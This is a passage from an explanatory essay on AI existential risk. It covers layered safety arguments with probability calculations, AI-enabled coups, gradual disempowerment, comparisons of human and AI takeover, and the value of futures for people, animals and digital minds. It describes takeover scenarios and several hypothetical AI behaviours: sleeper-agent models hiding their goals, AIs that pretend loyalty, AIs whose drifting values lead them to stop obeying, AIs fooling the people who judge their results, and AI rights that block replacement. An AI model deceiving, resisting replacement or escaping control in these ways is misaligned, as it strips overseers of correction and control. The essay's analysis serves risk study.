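If accidents lead to bans, preventing an accident can also prevent a ban. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues want people to be ready to use an accident to bring about a ban, though not to cause accidents.

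Two critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that mass automation could provide the shock instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that grew out of similar worries. Unrest in Europe would also do little to stop development in the United States or China.

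In 2026, companies and governments talked about slowing AI down, but no ban resulted. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier AI together. Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant it and said he thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

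Anthropic later did slow down slightly. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

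The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities very little, because other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

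Governments were further apart than the companies. In September, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that he wanted a single set of global principles for frontier AI. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. About a week later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

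The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A principle like this might eventually support a ban, but it would also let developers build AI as fast as possible, as long as each believes it is still in control.

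### AI with goals that leave people alone

Cappelen and colleagues count an AI as aligned if it does not aim to destroy humanity, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. It need not be good or obedient. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space.

Svarc adds in *Defending Alignment* that conflict need not end in destruction, because countries have competing goals and seek power but usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with this argument but reply that countries deter one another because they are similarly strong, whereas people probably could not deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also note that, over thousands of years, countries might well cause a catastrophe themselves.

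An AI might come into conflict with people over resources and power, as described earlier. Cappelen and colleagues add two reasons for conflict that come from the way companies build and sell AI. Companies want AI workers that promote their own success, often at another company's expense, so developers will train systems to take sides in human conflicts. Companies also have little use for an indifferent AI. A laboratory whose AI flew off into space and harmed nobody would go back to work on one that stayed and did what it was told, so indifference would protect people only until someone built the next system.

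The AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Alignment could still succeed, because a model might behave well even if nobody can guarantee it.

Some futures that pass this low bar are not human victories. In one, AI seizes the Earth and keeps people in a kind of wildlife refuge. In another, people escape to Mars or live on spaceships that keep fleeing the AI. On this route, people remain in control of the long-run future only when AI does what they intend.

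### Catching dangerous systems

Oversight could save people even if some powerful systems had the goal of destroying them. The best argument for oversight is that AI can help with it. If each generation of trustworthy systems makes the next easier to check, safety could improve faster than the danger grows.

Cappelen and colleagues object that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks add up. Suppose oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year. The chance that it fails at least once in a thousand years is:

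1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Keeping the total risk below 5% would require an annual risk of about one in 20,000. AI might help reduce the average risk to that level, but new abilities would sometimes arrive before the means to control them. Developers might also respond to each gain in safety by building something more powerful, as they have done so far.

The calculation assumes that the danger never passes. If people got through a few difficult decades and then found a permanent solution, the annual risk could fall towards zero, and most of the total risk would come from those decades.

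The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that aligned AIs, rather than people, might restrain the misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story and illustrate it with a simple model. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If only one exists, people have a 50% chance of surviving. If there are thousands and they bargain rather than fight, the aligned half might secure about half of all resources for people, which most of us would prefer to a 50% chance of getting everything. But the AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone anyway, or the aligned ones might be weaker because alignment makes them less capable.

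Oversight in 2026 relies heavily on developers' assessments of their own models. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wants mandatory outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all of these, but expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, as quoted by Faisal, there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. A good assessment of this year's model may therefore reveal little about the safety of next year's model.

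### The chance that every layer fails

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four routes as layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. They compare this to tossing up to four coins, where heads on any toss saves humanity and tails means tossing the next coin. To find the chance of destruction, multiply four numbers:

1. the chance that there is no technical plateau
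2. the chance that there is no ban, given no technical plateau
3. the chance that alignment fails, given neither plateau
4. the chance that oversight fails, given that everything else has failed

If each of these is 50%, the result is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Giving each layer a 90% chance of working yields a risk of 0.01%, while giving each a 10% chance yields about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is far too confident, given the problems with every layer, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To keep the risk down to 5%, even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% has to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

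The 6.25% is low mainly because this example gives a 75% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful. If it does, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If someone lowered the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 10% because of the progress in 2026, and changed nothing else, the overall risk would rise from 6.25% to about 11%.

Each number in the list takes account of earlier failures, so the method does not assume that the layers are independent. But it is easy to forget this and multiply four separate guesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses the same problem for alignment techniques: using several gives no more protection than using one if they all fail under the same conditions.

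Racing between developers could be such a condition, because it makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time for alignment and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting a good example encourages other companies to copy its safety practices, but also to race towards superintelligence.

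Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense race. Each layer has an 80% chance of failing if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't, and the layers are otherwise independent. Each layer still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is:

(0.5 × 0.8⁴) + (0.5 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 20.6%

This is more than three times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the futures with a race. The table shows what happens as the race matters more:

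| Chance that each layer fails in a race | Chance that each layer fails without one | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 40% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 12.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 20.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 32.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The step-by-step method gives the same answers if we update the chance of failure after each layer fails. In the row with 80% and 20%, the first layer has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, that is evidence of a race, so the chance that the second layer fails rises to 68%. If the earlier layers have all failed, the chance is about 76% for the third and 79% for the fourth.

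This example probably overstates the effect, because a race cannot change what is scientifically possible. If the technical plateau has a 50% chance of failing with or without a race, and racing affects only the other three layers, the total is 13%. Some failures may also make another layer more likely to work. For example, a visible failure of oversight that people survive could lead to a ban.

Dung objects that the method can only give an upper bound, because people might survive in a way not on the list. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the list leaves out much. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. The friend could have some other reason, but probably won't.

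### Succeeding without much preparation

According to the "success without dignity" argument, people could avoid an AI takeover even if they prepare badly. On this view, the chance of avoiding one is more than 10% even if the field that studies existential risk from AI barely grows and makes no surprising breakthroughs.

The argument depends on first making AI of roughly human ability trustworthy. As in the earlier case for partial alignment, a little training might be enough to make such systems follow instructions, especially if deceiving a supervisor is difficult and risky. Companies could add fairly simple checks, such as training some AIs to look for faults in others. If this worked and was cheap, trustworthy systems would greatly outnumber dangerous ones. They could then search for a lasting solution to alignment, convincingly demonstrate the danger, or fix enough security holes to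 contain even very capable systems.

This could go wrong if AI went from human ability to far beyond it too quickly, if human-level AI had ambitious goals, or if a few dangerous systems could defeat many safe ones. In this argument, each is plausible but less than 50% likely. The chance that at least one happens could still be high. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%.

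The argument dates from when developers used very little reinforcement learning. According to the argument, more training on the results of long tasks would make things worse, because an AI can get good results by fooling the people who judge them. Developers have since done more of this training. But it still seems right that imperfect efforts can succeed. People have eradicated smallpox and avoided nuclear war since 1945 despite many mistakes, and a mosquito net with holes can still prevent malaria.

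### A handover that people accept

People could also lose control without a fight and mostly be pleased with the result. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Greg Colbourn (2023) asked optimists what they expected to happen. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI's economic effects, answered by describing a gradual handover in ten steps.

In Barnett's scenario, AI improves without sudden jumps, so researchers roughly know what is coming. Governments pass wide-ranging laws before AI is dangerous enough to take over, and companies spend billions on safety to pass audits. Training mostly works, because being good is usually simpler for an AI than lying, and the misalignment that remains is typically slight. Competition then pushes people to automate nearly every job, including management, which gives AI effective control of the world. Wages fall to almost nothing and people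 retire. A large welfare state supports those who own no capital, and the vast majority are materially better off than people were in 2023.

A reader asked how long people in this scenario could still change the direction of civilisation if they wanted to. Whether the outcome is a human victory or, at best, a comfortable near miss depends on the answer. Barnett says that competitive pressure forces people to adopt AI, so even if they seem to agree to the handover, their consent may not mean much.

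Barnett has also described a darker version, in which the AIs are content to work for people at first, but their values drift and they eventually stop listening. People lose their power or die out, possibly within years or decades, even though alignment was nearly perfect and nobody was deceived. Barnett considers this somewhat likely but gives it no more than a 50% chance, mainly because people could ask AI to predict the problem and help prevent it. However, people might ignore the advice or fail to cooperate.

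People would find it hard to know when to object. Vredenburgh, another critic of Cappelen and colleagues, points out that when a risk builds up slowly, no single development raises the danger enough to justify a ban, even if the developments together are disastrous.

People could replace any AI that takes too much power with one that takes less. Barnett assumes that no replacement would be perfect either, and that people might eventually give AIs legal rights that prevent their replacement. On a more hopeful view, people would lose some influence to imperfectly aligned AIs only once. If they lose 10% once, they keep 90% for good, but if they lose 1% of what remains every year, they have about 37% left after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. In either case, people would still look firmly in control after ten years, so anyone who estimates the chance of a human victory needs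 to say how long people must stay in control.

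## How good a future under human control would be

If people keep control of AI, the future could still be anything from a worldwide tyranny to a civilisation better than anyone can now imagine. It depends on who holds power and what they value. A public that controls AI through elections, courts and markets can correct its mistakes, but a small group with an obedient AI might never have to listen to anyone else. People could also start with broad control and slowly lose it as AI takes over the work that made governments and companies depend on them. Even if power stays widely shared and everyone is rich and free, the future might be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

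### Rule by a small group

Dictators have always needed help from people who can refuse to give it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove this limit, because machines could do all of these people's jobs. They mean AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. With such AI, they think, a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

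A head of state might seize power fairly openly. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a hostile rival hurries to replace its soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders, including orders that make a coup possible.

The head of an AI company might work in secret instead. He could tell his AI staff to make the next generation of models loyal to him alone, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next until the army was using models loyal to him. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to build weapons or hack into military robots. They might need only a small force,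 since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

After the coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, leaving nobody who could restrain him. AI could keep pursuing his goals far into the future. If his country led the world in AI, he might extend his rule to other countries. A forum post about the work, *AI-enabled coups*, calls the danger comparable in importance to an AI takeover but much more neglected. A coup could also become an AI takeover if the plotter relied on an AI that only pretended to be loyal and soon lost power to it.

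Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share new capabilities with several independent groups. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Many of these safeguards need the cooperation of the leaders they are meant to restrain, so they would have to be in place before a leader could act without anyone else's consent.

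### Losing influence slowly

Most people could lose their influence without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither has ever been able to run without them. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and when the paper was written, workers' share of output had stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, most of that money stops going to workers, and companies and governments have less reason to care what people want.

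Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers died out with them, which limited how much harm it could do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without any human followers.

People might use one kind of power to protect another, for example by passing laws that preserve jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop people from losing power.

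They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would have ten times as much as before but almost no say in civilisation's direction. In the absolute kind, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a single measure of human influence doesn't show how that influence is distributed. The remaining 1% might belong to everyone or to a few shareholders. The outcome counts as a human victory only while people can still take back control.

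*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with people who work with AI assistants. If people with assistants are more productive but the AI subtly changes the values their work expresses, important work could gradually diverge from what people want even while people are still doing it.

Oil states offer a rough comparison because they live off oil rather than their citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that this gives them little incentive to look after their people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments spend much of their oil money on their citizens but give them little political power, so these two countries look more like relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment. Norway was already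 a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which gives some support to the paper's advice to pass such taxes before governments stop needing workers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, as if society wouldn't put up a serious fight. Expectations can also change what happens. A bank can fail because its customers think it will, and fear of losing control to AI could start strikes, new political movements or violent conflict long before AI is powerful enough to take over. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. A government that used loyal AI to put down the unrest would end up close to the coup scenario.

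### A human dictator or a misaligned AI?

In a Forethought research note, Davidson leans tentatively towards the view that it would be better for an AI to seize the world than for a person to do it, partly because people who seize power are often callous or vengeful. Davidson adds that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does, whereas developers can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. A human ruler is also more likely to make a disastrous mistake, such as mishandling a threat, although AI advisers could help with that.

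Davidson also gives a reason to expect the opposite. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but an AI's values could be almost anything, and the minds that take over tend to be those with the worst values. Suppose we could score how good a mind's values are, and the scores of both humans and AIs follow a bell curve. Human scores average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and AI scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If only minds that score below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, so the AIs that take over are worse even though AIs are better on average.

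The example is too pessimistic about AI if, as Davidson argues, an AI can reject human authority and still have fairly decent aims. If the willingness to seize power were unrelated to how good a mind's other values are, the AIs that took over would still average 1, and the people who took over would average 0. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and the example.

Commenters on Forethought's note, also posted on the forum LessWrong, raised several objections. One agreed with Davidson about AI trained mainly on human writing and lightly corrected by human feedback, but not about AI trained heavily on the results of its work. Davidson had also worried about such training because it rewards productivity rather than kindness. Developers have since done much more of it, which weakens his case. However, the experiments described earlier show that developers can train good character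 at the same time.

Another commenter pointed out that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas a goal that an AI acquired by accident could easily lead to extinction. Someone replied that every past conqueror, including Hitler, needed other people, but a dictator with obedient AI could kill almost everyone and replace them with machines whose company he preferred. The commenter answered that most of what people want involves other people, and that survivors of a terrible regime could still hope for a better one. That hope is weaker if AI can keep the regime in power indefinitely.

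Another commenter argued that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it barely succeeds with worlds where it barely fails. An AI that is only narrowly misaligned is more likely than most unaligned AIs to have kept some human values, so preventing its takeover may gain less than a comparison of average outcomes suggests.

None of this shows whether takeover by an AI or by a person is worse on average, but particular cases are easier to compare. An AI that kills everyone is worse than an ordinary autocrat, but a ruler who tortures his enemies forever is worse than an AI that takes power and treats people decently. An estimate that counts every human victory as good will therefore be too optimistic.

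### Measuring a future against the best one possible

Most discussion of AI risk is about avoiding disaster. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that this focus could leave most of the future's possible value unrealised. He separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid one. A misaligned AI takeover counts as a failure to survive even if people live through it.

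The scale comes from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill. Extinction with no worthwhile successor scores 0, and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future is "near-best" if it has at least 90% of that value and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. *No Easy Eutopia* defines these percentages using gambles, so a future scores 50% if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction score below 0.

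MacAskill's main illustration uses an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best one if we survive. He thinks survival is somewhat more likely than that and the value somewhat lower. The expected value is:

0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. By this measure, the problem of poor futures is 72 ÷ 2 = 36 times as large as the problem of not surviving. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival, because 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%.

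The ratio depends heavily on both numbers. The first three rows of this table use MacAskill's figures, and the other two show what happens if surviving futures are better than he expects:

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best possible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
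| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |

Working on a bigger problem does not necessarily do more good. MacAskill thinks it is unclear how much anyone can do now to make a surviving civilisation flourish, and he calls this the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two problems are of roughly similar priority.

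### Why a pleasant future might score so low

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. This future could still contain a serious moral mistake that nobody living there notices, even though it sounds close to the best possible.

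A future under human control might have far too few people, for instance, if it's good to create more happy people. People might also ban something enormously valuable, or be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, a society that devotes its resources to art and achievement could miss most of the bliss it could have produced. If knowledge and friendship matter too, people could make the same mistake as the AI in Yudkowsky's example, which produced the feeling of discovery without any discoveries. Past societies made mistakes this large. Many accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong.

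One bad mistake can ruin a future if the future's value is a product of several factors rather than a sum. Suppose the factors are happiness, freedom, diversity, population and the treatment of digital beings, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the last is worth 0.1, although its average score is 0.82.

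Moorhouse and MacAskill also model each factor's score as a random number between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The best feasible future, taken as the one at the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64, so the average future is worth about 5% as much. Only about 0.6% of futures are mostly-great, meaning they reach at least half the value of the best feasible one.

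This result depends on two assumptions, that the factors multiply and that they are independent. Here is what happens if we change either one:

| How the five factors combine | Average future, compared with the best feasible one | Share of futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, with independent scores | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, with the same score on every factor | 17% | 13% |
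| Averaged, with independent scores | 55% | 62% |

The scores probably aren't independent, because how wise a society is might affect how well it does on most factors. But whether to multiply or average the scores makes a bigger difference, and that is a question about ethics rather than AI.

### Which moral views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few likely futures as mostly-great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. Someone who thinks twice as many happy planets are twice as good has a fussy view. A civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so by that view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even filling all the galaxies might not make the future mostly-great, because the best use of a planet could produce far more value than an ordinary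 good use.

Other views put an upper limit on value, so even a small paradise can come close to it. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to matter. Value then grows almost in proportion to the resources people use well, which makes the view fussy again.

If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose the view counts them separately. One happy star system gets halfway to the upper limit of 1, and one miserable system gets halfway to a lower limit of −1. If people fill all 10²² stars they can reach with happiness, apart from one miserable system, the total is at most:

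1 − 0.5 = 0.5

A mistake in one star system out of 10²² has halved the value of the future. On a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, that one system would make almost no difference, so the view is easygoing. But it has the strange consequence that if the good and bad in millions of galaxies cancelled out exactly, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

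Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy, but admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Many people would prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Such gambles define the scale, so these people should score the utopia above 60%. They could agree with Moorhouse and MacAskill about what will happen and still rate it much higher.

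### Aiming, trading and settling for less

People can sometimes hit a narrow target by aiming at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people build aeroplanes because they set out to. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people could aim at a mostly-great future in the same way.

They doubt that most people will agree on what such a future is and want to bring it about, even with superintelligent advisers. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them strange and refuse to act on them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same conclusion. Present agreement about health and wealth may not last, because people whose values lead to the same choices in ordinary life can still disagree about what to do with a galaxy.

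Trade could help even if people don't fully agree on what they value. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members have both.

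Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. If groups carried out even a small share of such threats, the suffering might outweigh much of the good.

Trade also requires somebody with the right values to have something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand has them. If power is spread across billions of people, millions of those who share it have the right values. If ten people picked at random hold all the power, the chance that at least one of them does is:

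1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

The people who lead a coup would probably be worse than ten people chosen at random. Even if they governed tolerably, the coup could do lasting damage by excluding nearly everyone who might have improved the future.

MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, given survival, was below 1% of what it could be. He raised this to closer to 10% because of these arguments, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. He would rather people aim for what he calls "viatopia" than choose one ideal future now and pursue it. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully while keeping their options open.

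An article in Forethought's newsletter argues for the more radical step of handing control to AI that pursues the good, because people may use the future so poorly by default. It suggests a compromise in which present human values govern nearby space and AI produces as much value as possible farther away. Even if people freely agreed to this, they would have to trust the AI's idea of the good before they could check what it did with distant galaxies.

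A low score can also be misleading. A future worth 5% of the best feasible one might have no poverty, disease or war, and be better than today's world in almost every way. The people living in it would be happy. For anyone who mainly wants to know whether the transition will go well for people alive now, the chance of such a future matters much more than how far it falls short of the best one.

### Animals and digital minds

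A future that is good for people could still be terrible for other beings. In March 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, held a week-long debate on the claim that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. Its announcement, *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), calls the question relatively neglected.

Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, put the probability at about 30%. He counts AGI as going well for people if they are at least as well off as now, and for animals if the balance of their good and bad experiences improves and the good outweighs the bad. He started at 50% because he was very uncertain, then lowered the figure because he expects successful alignment to give AI roughly the values of an average person today. Those values allow factory farming, and people farm and kill more than 70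 billion land animals a year.

AGI could end factory farming by making it cheap to grow meat without animals, but regulators, politicians and consumers could each obstruct this. Eckerström Liedholm is more worried about wild animals, whose suffering doesn't depend on farming and which most people ignore. If people settled other planets and took nature with them, they could multiply that suffering enormously. He also thinks that the sooner AGI arrives, the worse it will probably be for animals, because people will have less time to start caring about them before AI makes present values permanent.

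*Animals will be ok if humans are ok* takes the opposite view, arguing that people care about animals to some extent and that 1% of extreme abundance would still be extreme abundance for animals. This resembles the earlier argument that an AI with a very slight concern for people would spare them. The animal argument works best for farmed animals, because people could stop harming them at little cost. Wild animals may need much more than spare wealth, since someone would have to work out how to help them and persuade others to allow it. A commenter in *AGI & Animals Symposium* argues that the total welfare of animals has so far followed changes in land use rather than people's feelings about them. If that continues, kinder attitudes alone may not help much.

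Digital minds could matter even more, because they might vastly outnumber people and animals. If AI systems can have experiences and people own them like any other software, their lives could be much worse than they need to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do that, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. Trade offers some hope, since a minority who cared about digital minds could pay others to treat them better, perhaps very cheaply.

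Giving AI systems equal rights would not automatically solve the problem. Digital minds could multiply quickly, win every vote and end human control by legal means. Their rule might be good, but if human values matter in a way theirs don't, most of the value of the future could be lost. Eckerström Liedholm sees a similar danger in an AI that weighs every animal's experiences equally with people's. Tiny sea creatures are so numerous that such an AI might accept human extinction as a small loss if it helped them. He would rather AI companies included some concern for animals in the general principles they train AI to follow, as Anthropic has begun to do.

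## Turning arguments into a probability distribution

A probability tree can turn arguments like these into numbers. It splits the future at a series of questions, and the probability of an ending is the product of the conditional probabilities along its path, as in the earlier calculation with four layers of protection. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) draw a tree for AI whose first three questions are whether transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, whether it takes over, and whether its goals are misaligned. Transformative AI means machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, which is a slightly higher bar than AGI.

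### A tree for the three outcomes

To apply this tree to the three outcomes, we can change its last question to ask whether an AI that takes over has nearly human goals or alien ones. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century, and an AI takeover a 30% chance if it does. They also think that 15% of takeovers would be near misses and the rest total unaligned victories. Then:

Total unaligned victory = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 23%

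Near miss = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ 4%

The other 73% consists of a 10% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century and a 63% chance that it arrives but doesn't take over. If 5% of the futures in that 63% end in a collapse that leaves nobody in control, the chance of collapse is about 3% and the chance of human victory is about 60%. If a small group holds power in a fifth of human victories, the 60% splits into 12% for rule by a few and 48% for broad control.

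The table shows what happens if this person changes one number and keeps the others:

| Outcome | Original estimate | Chance of AGI falls to 60% | Chance of takeover rises to 60% | Near misses rise to 60% of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI this century | 10% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Total unaligned victory | 23% | 15% | 46% | 11% |
| Near miss | 4% | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| Nobody in control | 3% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
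| Human victory, rule by a few | 12% | 8% | 7% | 12% |
| Human victory, broad control | 48% | 32% | 27% | 48% |

Lowering the chance of AGI reduces the probability of every outcome that involves AGI by the same proportion. Raising the chance of takeover moves probability from human victory to the two outcomes in which AI is in control, unaligned victory and near misses. Changing the share of near misses only moves probability between those two, so two people could disagree completely about near misses and still agree on the chance of a human victory.

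In reality the inputs would often change together. Better alignment would probably make a takeover less likely, and would also bring the goals of any AI that did take over closer to human values. If the chance of a takeover halved to 15% and the share of takeovers that are near misses rose to 40%, the chance of total unaligned victory would fall from 23% to 8%, but the chance of a near miss would rise from 4% to 5%.

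Growiec and Prettner add a fourth question, which is whether an AI that starts with good goals can correct them as people learn more about what they need. If it cannot, they expect it to end in disaster too. Writing *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the chances that transformative AI arrives, takes over, is misaligned, and cannot correct its goals, they get:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Doom in this formula means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that starts out aligned and goes wrong later, which the threefold division would often count as a near miss. A takeover in the paper's tree can include people voluntarily handing over decisions, which they might do to save money or keep up with rivals. The best outcome in the tree is therefore also a takeover, by an AI that stays aligned.

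Growiec and Prettner made up several sets of inputs to roughly match well-known people's estimates of doom. Three of these sets give similar answers for doom but imply very different futures:

| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | No transformative AI | It arrives but doesn't take over | Doom | It takes over and stays aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
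| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 15% | 65% |

Someone who knew only the doom column would think that these three views were almost the same.

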